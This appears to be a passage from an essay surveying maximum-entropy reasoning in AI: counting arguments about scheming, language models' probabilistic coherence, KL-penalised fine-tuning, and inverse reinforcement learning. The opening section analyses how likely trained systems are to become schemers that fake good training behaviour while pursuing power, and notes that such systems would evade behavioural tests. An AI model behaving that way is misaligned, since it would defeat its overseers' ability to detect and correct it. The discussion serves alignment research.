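In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and other defenders of counting accept that it is wrong to count functions and propose counting programs instead. Suppose a program has to fill exactly 20 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 2^15, or 32,768, programs contain it. If a table of memorised answers takes 15 bits, only 2^5, or 32, programs contain it, even counting every variation in how they handle unseen problems. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will find the rule, for the same reason that Solomonoff's prior favours short programs.

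So the addition example doesn't refute this version. But it is no longer clear which way the argument points. A schemer's program might be shorter because it can leave the goal to chance, while a helpful system has to specify what helping means. It might also be longer because it needs extra machinery to plan and deceive. If the helpful goal takes h extra bits and the deception takes d, the odds in favour of scheming are

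2^(h − d).

The odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of scheming if h − d = 10, and about 1,000 to 1 against it if h − d = −10. Nobody has measured either h or d, and both depend on the programming language. One participant argues that d would be small in a very capable system, because such a system must already be able to plan and deceive. The participant also notes that a deceptive program needs more computation when it runs, because it must keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that program length doesn't measure this extra computation.

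Another participant asks what counting possibilities adds once people weight them by simplicity. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for a coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. That confidence comes from the weights on the possible values, and the number of values matters only if it changes those weights.

In an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and the system learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. The change worked because going right and seeking the coin then led to different scores. A competent schemer would score well in every training episode, so more episodes of the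 same kind wouldn't make it less probable. Its probability would depend on the prior and on the path training takes, much as the two-lever agent's belief in hell survived because nothing the agent saw could test it.

The failure of the overfitting argument is weak evidence about scheming. It shows that training is strongly biased towards some functions, but a schemer needn't behave like a network that memorises its examples. It could follow a single simple rule, "gain power", both in training and afterwards. Belrose and Pope argue that what researchers know about training biases is evidence against scheming, for instance because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. They suggest that the probability of scheming is 0.1% or less. Supporting that figure requires evidence about the biases themselves, not just flaws in the counting argument.

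### What to measure instead

A better estimate would start with the training procedure that engineers use. Researchers could train many networks from different random starting points, then count how often each goal appears in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour. Researchers have done this on a small scale in CoinRun. They could also vary the architecture, the initial weights and the amount of data, as Mingard and Pakman did, to see which of these affects the proportions. Scheming is much harder to measure this way because a schemer would try to pass the tests, so researchers would also need evidence from the network's internal workings.

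Volume estimates could help where repeated training is too expensive. Scherlis and Belrose find that networks that overfit occupy smaller regions than networks that predict well. Someone could train a schemer and an honest system to equal training loss and compare their regions in the same way. But each estimate covers only the region around one network. If a typical scheming region were 2^20 times smaller than the honest one, and there were 1,000 such regions, the odds of scheming would be about 1 to 1,000. With a billion regions, they would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour. So the number of possible goals matters, but only together with the size of each region and how readily training reaches it.

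## How language models' probabilities respond to rewording and evidence

A language model's probabilities are much easier to measure than its goals. Researchers can ask the model how likely something is, or look up the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Nobody trains these models to maximise entropy, but their probabilities could still fail in two of the ways that the maximum entropy principle does. They might depend on how someone describes the facts, and they might change in response to evidence in ways that are inconsistent with conditioning.

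### The martingale test

The Friedman–Shimony theorem rests on the fact that a person who updates by conditioning can't expect their probability for an event to rise or to fall. A sequence of probabilities with this property is a *martingale*. Suppose someone has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and has seen 35 heads in 50 tosses. Their probability of heads on the next toss is 36/52, or .692. Another head would raise it to .698 and a tail would lower it to .679, but the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each result, is still .692. Ann's updates lacked this property, because every slip that changed her probability for "3 or 4" lowered it.

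Language models are convenient to test because they can generate the later evidence themselves. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave several models 50 results from a simulated coin, had them continue the sequence, and checked whether the average forecast drifted more than a Bayesian's would by chance, assuming a uniform prior. Most models passed over 25 further tosses, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Drift was more common over 100 tosses. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted.

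Part of this could come from occasional errors. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step adds up. At 1% per toss, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. They removed outliers to limit this effect.

It is also unclear whether this drift is a failure to condition. A model that writes one word at a time defines a single probability distribution over whole texts, and each new word comes from that distribution conditioned on the words before it. The model's later forecasts for the 150th toss, averaged over everything it might write before then, therefore equal its current forecast for that toss. So the drift means that the model forecasts the 51st and 150th tosses differently. That is a mistake about how coins behave, but Ann's problem was worse because her probability for one fixed event could only fall.

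Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having Llama 3.1 8B write a list of answers to the same common-sense question. The average probability of each option drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given separately. Fine-tuning with a penalty for drift also reduced it, without making the answers less accurate. Because the drift stops after about five answers, it looks more like a reaction to an unusual prompt than a fixed rule for updating.

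### The order of the evidence

The order of past coin tosses often affects a language model's forecast of the next one, though it shouldn't if all the tosses are alike. Seidenfeld showed a related fault in MaxEnt, whose predictions for the next roll of a die fit no exchangeable prior (one that ignores the order of results). In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trace this order effect in language models to positional encoding, the signal that marks each word's place in a text. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on coin tosses. Order affected the predictions with each of four common encodings, but made no difference beyond rounding error when positional encoding was removed.

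Chlon and colleagues also argue that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction but add little to the average loss. After 256 tosses, the forecasts of two Qwen2.5 models, each mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution, had logarithmic losses only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per toss higher than the Bayesian forecast. The effect can be larger in practical tasks. When they shuffled the evidence for factual questions, averaging a model's forecasts over several orders reduced its logarithmic loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. A small average effect also doesn't prevent somebody from choosing the order that produces the answer they want.

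Other apparent failures come from badly calibrated priors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more flips, and that most deviations came from these priors rather than faulty updating.

### Reasoning that strengthens a first opinion

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested fixed claims, such as whether some future event will happen. They had models reason step by step, and a second model, by default GPT-4o, rated how confident the text sounded at each stage, from 0 to 1. They then fitted the line

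change in probability = β₀ + M × starting probability.

If a model updates by conditioning, the expected change in its probability is zero whatever the starting probability, so M, the slope of the change against the starting probability, should be zero. M was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4. It averaged .037 on forecasting questions and .103 on questions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When M is .1, a claim that starts at .8 tends to gain .05 more at each step than one that starts at .3.

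Random errors in the ratings can't explain this. They would push M below zero, because a claim rated too high at first would usually be rated lower next. Writing style might explain some of it, since the ratings measure how firm the text sounds, and people often state a view more firmly at the end of an argument than at the beginning.

As in Ann's case, an observer can predict the direction of change. But these models changed their stated confidence just by reasoning, whereas relative-entropy updating changes nothing until a new constraint arrives and has no general tendency to strengthen opinions.

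### Comparing an answer with its parts

The equation that Friedman and Shimony used against MaxEnt can also serve as a test of language models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked related questions in separate conversations. In one example, several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The correct probability of closure is .307. The Gazette is careful with probability .258, and closure has a probability of .114 if it is careful and .374 if it isn't. These fit together, because

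.258 × .114 + .742 × .374 = .307.

A model's answers to the five questions should be consistent in the same way, even if they are all wrong. Potash measured in log-odds the gap between the direct answer and the sum. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from consistent errors. A gap that changes sign between wordings tends to average out. The "persistent" column estimates what would remain after removing this variation. It gives large gaps more weight than the first column does, so each column is useful only for comparing models. The last column shows whether direct answers were, on average, higher (+) or lower (−) than the sums.

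| Model | Average gap | Variation with wording | Persistent gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .08 | .16 | .08 | −.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .12 | .34 | .00 | +.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | .15 | .30 | .27 | +.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | .21 | .51 | .21 | +.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .26 | .50 | .28 | −.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | .26 | .53 | .11 | −.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | .37 | .64 | .35 | +.14 |

The best two models were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but only Gemini's persistent gap was clearly above zero, so averaging repeated answers would help GLM more than Gemini. The intervals are wide because the estimates of the persistent gap come from 57 questions.

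These results don't seem to come from a shared rule. MaxEnt errs in a known direction for some events. For example, the present probability it gives to rolling a 2 on the three-sided die is always too high. The models' gaps, by contrast, varied mainly from question to question, and the small overall biases were in opposite directions.

### Complements and finer divisions

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models' probabilities violated basic identities of probability theory. Some models now do much better on the simplest of these. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1. But GPT-5 still sometimes judged "A and B" more likely than A, or "A or B" less likely than A.

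Li, He and Li (2026) also tested finer divisions in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it or do neither. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen, they both read the probability of "yes" as the first word of the answer and asked the model to state a probability.

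Because exactly one label applies, any coherent set of answers must have the averages in the second column.

| Statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | .333 | .380 | .238 | .342 |
| "The label is not X" | .667 | .674 | .498 | .713 |
| "The label is Y or Z" | .667 | .624 | .435 | not asked |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14, and Qwen's first-word probabilities sum to 0.71. For individual pairs, the sum of the probabilities of "X" and "not X" differs from 1 by an average of .064 for Jev, .293 for Qwen's first-word probabilities and .122 for its stated probabilities. Qwen's two sets of answers err in opposite directions, so it's hard to say which, if either, represents the model's degrees of belief.

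"Not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, so comparing their probabilities is a good test of whether a model's answers depend on the description. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for the two differed by .060 on average, while its answers to identical requests differed by .012. For Qwen's first word, the figures were .106 and .005. The wording therefore has an effect well beyond random variation. Potash's comparison is less clear evidence of this because it didn't repeat each wording, so some of the variation between wordings may be random.

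The models' behaviour only partly resembles MaxEnt's. Jev's separate probabilities for Y and Z add up to .137 more than its probability for "Y or Z", so splitting an alternative and adding up the pieces gives a higher number, as it does under MaxEnt when "colourful" is split into its many colours. However, in both models, naming the alternatives within one question gave a *lower* probability than asking about "not X". MaxEnt's probabilities also always sum to 1 within any one language and conflict only when the language changes, whereas these models gave incoherent answers even though every question repeated the same definitions of the same three labels.

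### Betting against a model

Incoherent probabilities allow a bettor to make a guaranteed profit. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. In one case, a model gave a probability of .4000 to a small fall, .3833 to a small rise and .8167 to either. Someone who buys bets on the first two at those prices and sells a bet on the third gains .0334 whatever happens, or .0111 per unit staked.

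The largest certain profit per unit staked is also the size of the biggest change to any single forecast needed to make all the forecasts coherent, when that change is kept as small as possible. Across 14 related questions, it was .002 for GPT-OSS-120B and .199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a much larger difference than the one in their accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts could be made coherent with changes of at most 0.2 percentage points, but at least one of Mistral's would have to change by about 20 points.

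Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. This is again probably because the model processes each question as a separate text, and nothing in ordinary training forces its answers to agree. Someone using MaxEnt, by contrast, derives all the answers from a single distribution.

### Teaching models to update

In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Bayesian teaching*, in which they fine-tuned language models to copy the guesses of an ideal Bayesian. In each of the task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The ideal Bayesian begins with a prior over how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time, then conditions on each choice.

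Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared Qiu's Bayes-taught models with models trained on the users' true choices. Starting from Gemma 2 9B, the Bayes-taught version agreed with the teacher 84% of the time and the other version 69%, while the untrained model was close to the 33% expected by chance. The Bayes-taught version may have done better because the teacher's guesses use only the evidence so far, while the true choices also depend on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed.

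The Bayes-taught model also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the teacher's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Tsvilodub and colleagues could estimate the user's preferences from both models' internal activity. Transferring this information from the Bayes-taught model to the other model improved the other model's recommendations, though they were still not as good as the Bayes-taught model's. This suggests the training changed more than the final answers.

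The model agrees with a teacher whose prior the researchers chose, on a task where all the evidence consists of ordinary events. This agreement doesn't show how the model would respond to news like Judy's, which gives only a conditional probability. A closer comparison with MaxEnt would be to tell a model a die's expected value and check whether its probability for "3 or 4" falls both when that value is high and when it is low.

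Better probabilities don't guarantee better decisions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models tables of past cases and asked for both a probability and a choice. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5 and several other models made no errors that incurred a loss when the cases had at most one feature. Such errors appeared with three and five features, mainly because the models' probabilities were inaccurate. Some of these inaccuracies may reflect a different prior. The prompt didn't mention that the outcome depended only on how many features were present, and the models' losses fell when Sun and colleagues scored them by a rule that also considered which features were present. Training models to report accurate probabilities improved the reports but not necessarily the choices, and training on choices alone improved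 the choices without improving the probabilities.

### Networks trained to imitate conditioning

*Prior-data fitted networks*, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021, learn to condition on data from the start. Their designers write a program that draws a hypothesis from a prior and simulates data from that hypothesis. The network sees part of each simulated dataset and predicts a hidden result, and the designers score the prediction by logarithmic loss. As with the forecasts for the die, the expected loss is lowest when the prediction matches the correct probabilities, which here are the Bayesian ones. Training on enough simulated datasets therefore pushes the network towards conditioning, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

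The best-known example is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on millions of artificial tables from randomly generated causal models, and it makes predictions for a real table without further training. Like TabPFN, a language model learns by reducing logarithmic loss, but it trains on human writing, where the order of a list often carries information and few passages resemble repeated tosses of one coin.

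A prior-data fitted network's prior can be inspected, but its designers still have to choose it. If they simulate coins whose biases are uniformly distributed, they train the network to give heads a probability of 2/3 after a single head. If they draw the biases from Jeffreys's prior, the target is 3/4. Both networks would pass a martingale test if their training succeeded, so the designers can't use the test to choose between these priors, although it can detect a departure from conditioning.

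## Fine-tuning and reward inference by entropy methods

To change a language model's behaviour, developers often train it to produce texts that earn a higher reward, while penalising its relative entropy from the base model. This penalty brings the mathematics of MaxEnt into training. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) defines the maximum entropy principle in similar terms, as staying as close as possible to a reference distribution while fitting the data. The same mathematics appears when researchers try to infer people's preferences from their choices.

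### The base model as a prior

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, and a second network learns to predict which text they will prefer. Its score becomes the reward r(x) of a text x. Developers then adjust the language model's distribution p to make the following as large as possible:

Σ p(x) r(x) − β D(p, q),

where q is the base model and β sets the price of moving away from it. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The best distribution is

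p*(x) = q(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the total 1. To see why, substitute p* into the definition of relative entropy. For any p, this gives

Σ p(x) r(x) − β D(p, q) = β log Z − β D(p, p*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p is p*.

This is the solution to the Brandeis problem with a non-uniform prior, with texts in place of faces and 1/β in place of λ. So training with a KL penalty aims at a relative-entropy update under a constraint on expected reward. Jaynes fixed the expected value and solved for the multiplier, whereas developers choose the multiplier and accept the resulting expected reward.

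The choice of β has a large effect. If two texts differ in reward by 1, training multiplies the odds between them by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With no penalty (β = 0), the optimum gives all the probability to the texts with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this *distribution collapse* and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

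Korbak and colleagues treat q as a prior, e^(r/β) as the evidence and p* as the posterior. The comparison is exact when developers impose a strict rule, such as a ban on curse words, because the update is then ordinary conditioning. With a graded reward, the algebra still matches Bayes' theorem, but it's less clear what has been observed. Halving β squares the factor by which the "evidence" multiplies the odds between two outputs, even though the developers have learned nothing new.

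### Quotas for a whole distribution

A reward for individual texts can't encode a requirement such as "half of all biographies should be about women", because no single biography can satisfy or violate it. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, impose such quotas with a method they describe as a generalisation of MaxEnt. They find the distribution closest to the base model, in relative entropy, that gives chosen features the required expected values. To do this, they estimate the multipliers from a sample of the base model's texts, then train a network to imitate the resulting distribution.

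They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. With a target of 50%, the trained model reached 36.7%. Both steps of the method can cause such a shortfall. The search for the multipliers stopped when the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a single share to be 10 percentage points off, and the network only approximates its target distribution.

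In another experiment, they set targets of 40% for biographies about science, 40% for art, 10% for business and 10% for sports. The model reached about 20%, 32%, 10% and 12%. The targets add up to 100%, so if each biography counts under only one heading, a model that met them exactly would never write about a politician or a soldier. On the same assumption, the share of biographies about people outside the four fields fell from about 58% to 26%.

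Adding a KL penalty to the training objective doesn't guarantee that training finds the optimum. When Khalifa and colleagues rewarded "very positive" texts, one method with a KL penalty produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times in 10,000 samples.

### The Judy Benjamin effect in fine-tuning

Relative-entropy updating made Judy less confident that she was in Red territory when she learned only the odds within it. The formula for p* implies a similar effect in fine-tuning. The following example derives this effect using invented percentages.

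Suppose a base model writes about nurses in 10% of its texts and makes 90% of those nurses women. Developers require half of the nurses to be women and otherwise want to stay as close as possible to the base model. The update that does this divides the weight of every text about a female nurse by 3 and multiplies the weight of every text about a male nurse by 3. The weights .09 and .01 both become .03, for a total of .06, while the other texts keep their weight of .90. Dividing by the new total of .96 leaves nurses in only 6.25% of texts.

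| | Base model | Relative-entropy update | Update that keeps nurses at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 9% | 3.1% | 5% |
| Male nurses | 1% | 3.1% | 5% |
| Other texts | 90% | 93.8% | 90% |
| Relative entropy from the base model (nats) | 0 | .041 | .051 |

The developers wanted the model to portray nurses more fairly, but the change also made it write about nurses less often. This shift reduces the divergence from the base model by only .01 nats, but the formula gives no reason to avoid it. The shift is larger when the base model is more lopsided. If 99% of the nurses had been women, the share of texts about nurses would have fallen to 2.2%. Developers can prevent the shift by fixing that share as a second constraint, just as Judy could keep Blue at 1/2 by treating "Red stays at 1/2" as part of her evidence.

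No shift occurs when the prompt fixes the topic. During training with prompts, the penalty applies to the model's response to each prompt, and the people who assemble the prompts decide how often each one appears. If the prompt is "Write a paragraph about a nurse", the model can't lower its penalty by writing about a plumber without ignoring the request. It can only change the proportions of men and women among the nurses it writes about, which is Adams conditioning. If the prompt is "Describe somebody's day at work", the model chooses the profession, so the shift occurs again.

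The effect applies to any early choice in a text. The optimal probability of an opening is

p*(opening) = q(opening) × (average of e^(r/β) over the base model's continuations) / Z.

For the nurses, this average is .9 × ⅓ + .1 × 3, or .6. So training makes an opening more or less common depending on how the base model would have continued it.

A quota over all biographies has a different side effect, which is to change the mix of professions. To raise the share of women from 7.4% to 50%, the ideal update multiplies the weight of every woman's biography by about 12.5, so professions that are more common among the women in the base model's texts take up a larger share. In their main results, Khalifa and colleagues report the share of women after this training but not the new mix of professions, which would test the prediction directly. Developers could run a similar test on any fine-tuned model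 by counting the topics it produces from open-ended prompts before and after training.

### Training without the penalty

Developers don't always need a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a set distance from the base model. It also describes a finding that, at a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward that the score was meant to track.

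When a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers can leave out the penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, without it in separate runs on mathematical reasoning, science questions and software tool use. The model improved at each new task, and its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Models that learned the same tasks by copying supplied answers lost much more of their earlier ability.

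Shenfeld and colleagues say this happens because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. If we sample answers from the base model and keep only the correct ones, the answers we keep follow the base model's distribution conditioned on being correct. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest relative entropy from the base model. They prove that a standard training method converges to the closest such distribution the model can represent, if the distributions it can represent form a convex set. The distributions a neural network can represent generally don't, so in practice the experiments matter more than the theorem.

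This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' account of collapse. With a pass/fail reward, many distributions over correct answers are equally good, and the starting point influences which one training reaches. If the reward is graded and a single text scores highest, the optimal policy without a penalty writes that text every time.

Conditioning on success also changes how often a model makes each early choice. Suppose a model starts half its proofs by induction and half by contradiction, and 50% of the induction proofs succeed but only 10% of the others do. Then five-sixths of its successful proofs use induction. This shift is useful in mathematics. But if a checker rejected 40% of the texts about nurses and no others, conditioning on acceptance would reduce the share of texts about nurses from 10% to 6.25%, as in the derivation above.

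Shenfeld and colleagues measured one side effect, forgetting. In a small test case, they trained a network to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then continued training on digits alone. How much it forgot about clothing depended closely on how far its answers about digits had moved. Inverse relative entropy, which swaps the old and new distributions, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and ordinary relative entropy explained 93%. For language models, the inverse version explained 71%. When the researchers supplied the correct digit labels closest to the network's original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

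They don't know why a larger shift on one task damages others, and they haven't tested the relationship in the largest models. Forgetting is also different from a drift in topics, since a model could keep all its test scores while writing about nurses less often.

### Inferring rewards from choices

So far we have assumed that the reward is known, but it usually has to come from people, who don't always agree. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators preferred the same text only 68% and 72% of the time. Another approach is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from what somebody does.

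*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses MaxEnt to infer a person's rewards from their behaviour. An observer records the averages of some features of the person's routes, such as travel time, then adopts the distribution over possible routes that has the greatest entropy and the same averages. In this distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to e^(reward), where the reward is a weighted sum of the route's features. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers from the entropy calculation, and the observer interprets them as how much the person cares about each feature.

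For example, suppose a commuter can take a 20-minute route or a 30-minute one, and the average trip lasts 22 minutes. They must take the faster route 80% of the time, four times as often as the slower one. Ten extra minutes make a route a quarter as likely, so five extra minutes make it half as likely. If a 25-minute route opens, the observer predicts that the commuter will use the three routes 57%, 29% and 14% of the time, from fastest to slowest.

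Economists and psychologists already had a similar rule for choices between separate options, and roboticists call it the *Boltzmann model*. It allows for mistakes, since people sometimes choose a worse option but rarely a much worse one.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard objection to this rule concerns a commuter who likes driving and taking the bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and the other half blue. The rule now treats driving, red buses and blue buses as three equally good options, and predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. With ten colours of bus, it predicts that the commuter will drive one day in eleven.

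This is the problem of "colourful" again, and it also distorts what an observer infers. If the commuter ignores the paint and still drives half the time, the observer sees the car chosen twice as often as either bus. The rule then gives the car a reward log 2 higher than each bus, although the commuter likes all three equally.

KL-penalised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. If we split a text into two equally good variants, they share the base model's probability for the text, and after training their combined probability equals what the single text would have had. An observer could do the same for the commuter by starting with 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, but someone has to decide that the two buses count as one option.

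Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose to make that decision with a measure of similarity. They divide the weight of each option by the amount of similar company it has:

p(x) ∝ e^(reward of x) / Σ s(x, y),

where the sum covers all options y, and s is large for similar options and small for different ones. If colour doesn't count as a difference, each bus gets half its former weight and the car returns to 1/2.

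They tested this with people choosing paths around an obstacle on a screen. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of the participants chose the left one. A second group saw the same left path but three similar good paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the repaired model predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did. The group had only 37 people, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. This result counts against the Boltzmann model but doesn't show that the repaired model is exactly right.

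The repair can also change what a robot learns from people. Twelve participants guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. In one task, they kept the mug away from a laptop. Because an arm can take infinitely many paths, the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of them. On the laptop task, with samples of up to 100 paths, the robot's conclusions from a single demonstration varied less under the repaired model. Its conclusions varied more when it learned from all twelve demonstrations at once.

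The repair requires choosing a similarity measure instead of a list. The car's probability falls back to a third if the measure treats colour as an important difference, or if it treats all transport as similar. Bobu and colleagues set the width of the measure automatically from the sampled paths, but someone still has to choose the features. Experiments like theirs can test that choice, though, because the similarity measure yields predictions about what people do.

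### Mistaking luck for choice

A different error arises when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a person can choose a safe option with a reward of 1 or a gamble that gives a reward of 3 with probability .1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is .3.

An observer might apply the exponential rule to whole histories, which include both the choice and its outcome. If they start with even odds between the two options and the true odds for the gamble, the weights are as follows:

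- Safe option: e^1, or 2.72
- Gamble and win: .1 × e^3, or 2.01
- Gamble and lose: .9 × e^0, or .90

The gamble's two outcomes have 52% of the total weight, so the observer predicts that the person will gamble slightly more than half the time. Wins make up 69% of the gamble's weight, so the observer is in effect assuming that people can influence whether they win.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced a version that avoids this by using *causal entropy*. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each choice, given what the person knows when they make it, and leaves out the entropy of chance events. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the entropy of a whole history is the causal entropy plus the entropy of chance events. The person's choices can change how often they face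 chance events, but not the odds of those events.

Maximising causal entropy along with expected reward gives the safe option a weight of e^1 and the gamble a weight of e^.3. The person then gambles 33% of the time and wins 10% of those gambles. The calculation averages the reward over the gamble's possible outcomes before applying the exponential. Reversing the order would always give a gamble more weight, because the exponential curves upwards.

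Keeping the true odds isn't enough, because an observer could fix the gamble's odds at 1 in 10 but still maximise the entropy of the whole history along with the reward.

| What the observer does | Predicted share who gamble | Assumed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Reweights whole histories | 52% | 69% |
| Keeps the odds, maximises the entropy of whole histories | 41% | 10% |
| Maximises causal entropy | 33% | 10% |

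The middle answer is above 33% because a gamble's uncertain outcome adds entropy regardless of what anyone wants. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and explains that it shifts the predicted behaviour towards situations with a lot of randomness. The fix, like the one for frost and aphids, follows the order of cause and effect.

Using the wrong model also leads to a wrong estimate of the reward. Suppose somebody values the prize at 3 and gambles 33% of the time, as causal entropy predicts. An observer who reweights whole histories would expect more gambling at that value, and would therefore infer that the prize is worth only about 1.5 to that person.

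The error disappears when each action has only one possible result. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that Ziebart's 2008 and 2010 models are identical in that case. The details of the calculation can matter as much as the choice of entropy. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared algorithms in a small grid world, using 50 demonstrations. Its own algorithm had an average error score of 55, compared with 634 for Ziebart's 2008 algorithm and 597 for the 2010 one. The paper suggests that approximations in the older algorithms caused the difference.

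The same distinction matters for language models that act as agents. A model writing a story controls every word, so if one continuation in ten would earn a reward of 3, it can learn to write that continuation 69% of the time. It can't change the odds of a chance event outside its control in the same way. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the formula for p* for an agent's whole history. If that history includes chance events, the formula can describe a distribution that no agent could produce, because it shifts the odds of those events as well as the agent's choices.

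### When people don't follow the model

Real people depart from the exponential rule in many ways. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask how wrong an observer's model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They find that, for an observer with unlimited data, the answer depends on what the observer needs to know.

An observer can safely use the Boltzmann model to infer which actions are best if the person being observed chooses the best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes. But to rank all possible ways of behaving, the observer can be wrong only about how strongly reward affects choice. With the causal entropy model, the observer can make a full ranking only if any error is limited to the weight on entropy.

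The commuter with coloured buses can violate even the weaker condition. If they take a bus 60% of the time, split evenly between red and blue, and drive the other 40%, the car is the most common single choice, so the observer concludes that driving is best.

A small error about how much a person discounts future rewards can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose a person values a reward next year at .90 of the same reward today, but the observer assumes .91. The observer might infer that the person gains 910 for entering a certain room and loses 1,000 on leaving it a year later. Under the observer's assumption, these cancel, since .91 × 1,000 is 910, so no observed behaviour could be evidence against them. At the true rate, the loss is worth only 900 today, so entering the room has a net value of 10. If the person's real rewards are all around 1, this false value of 10 would dominate any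 plan based on the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this can happen no matter how small the error in the discount rate is. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means opposite preferences, and show that no observer can guarantee an error below 0.5 in the inferred reward. The same holds for small errors about how actions affect the world.

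They also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because their measure of error in the reward ignores how strong a preference is. Mistaking someone who chooses tea 50.1% of the time for someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time counts as the largest possible error, even though the mistake may matter little.

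The result about discount rates is also a worst case. An observer who prefers small, simple rewards has no reason to invent the values 910 and 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards an observer considers might restore some guarantees, if the true reward is still among them. That limit acts as a prior that the person's behaviour can't fully justify.

Even a correct model of behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models this ambiguity is harmless if people use the inferred reward in the setting where it was learned. In a new setting, rewards that were equivalent before can lead to different actions.

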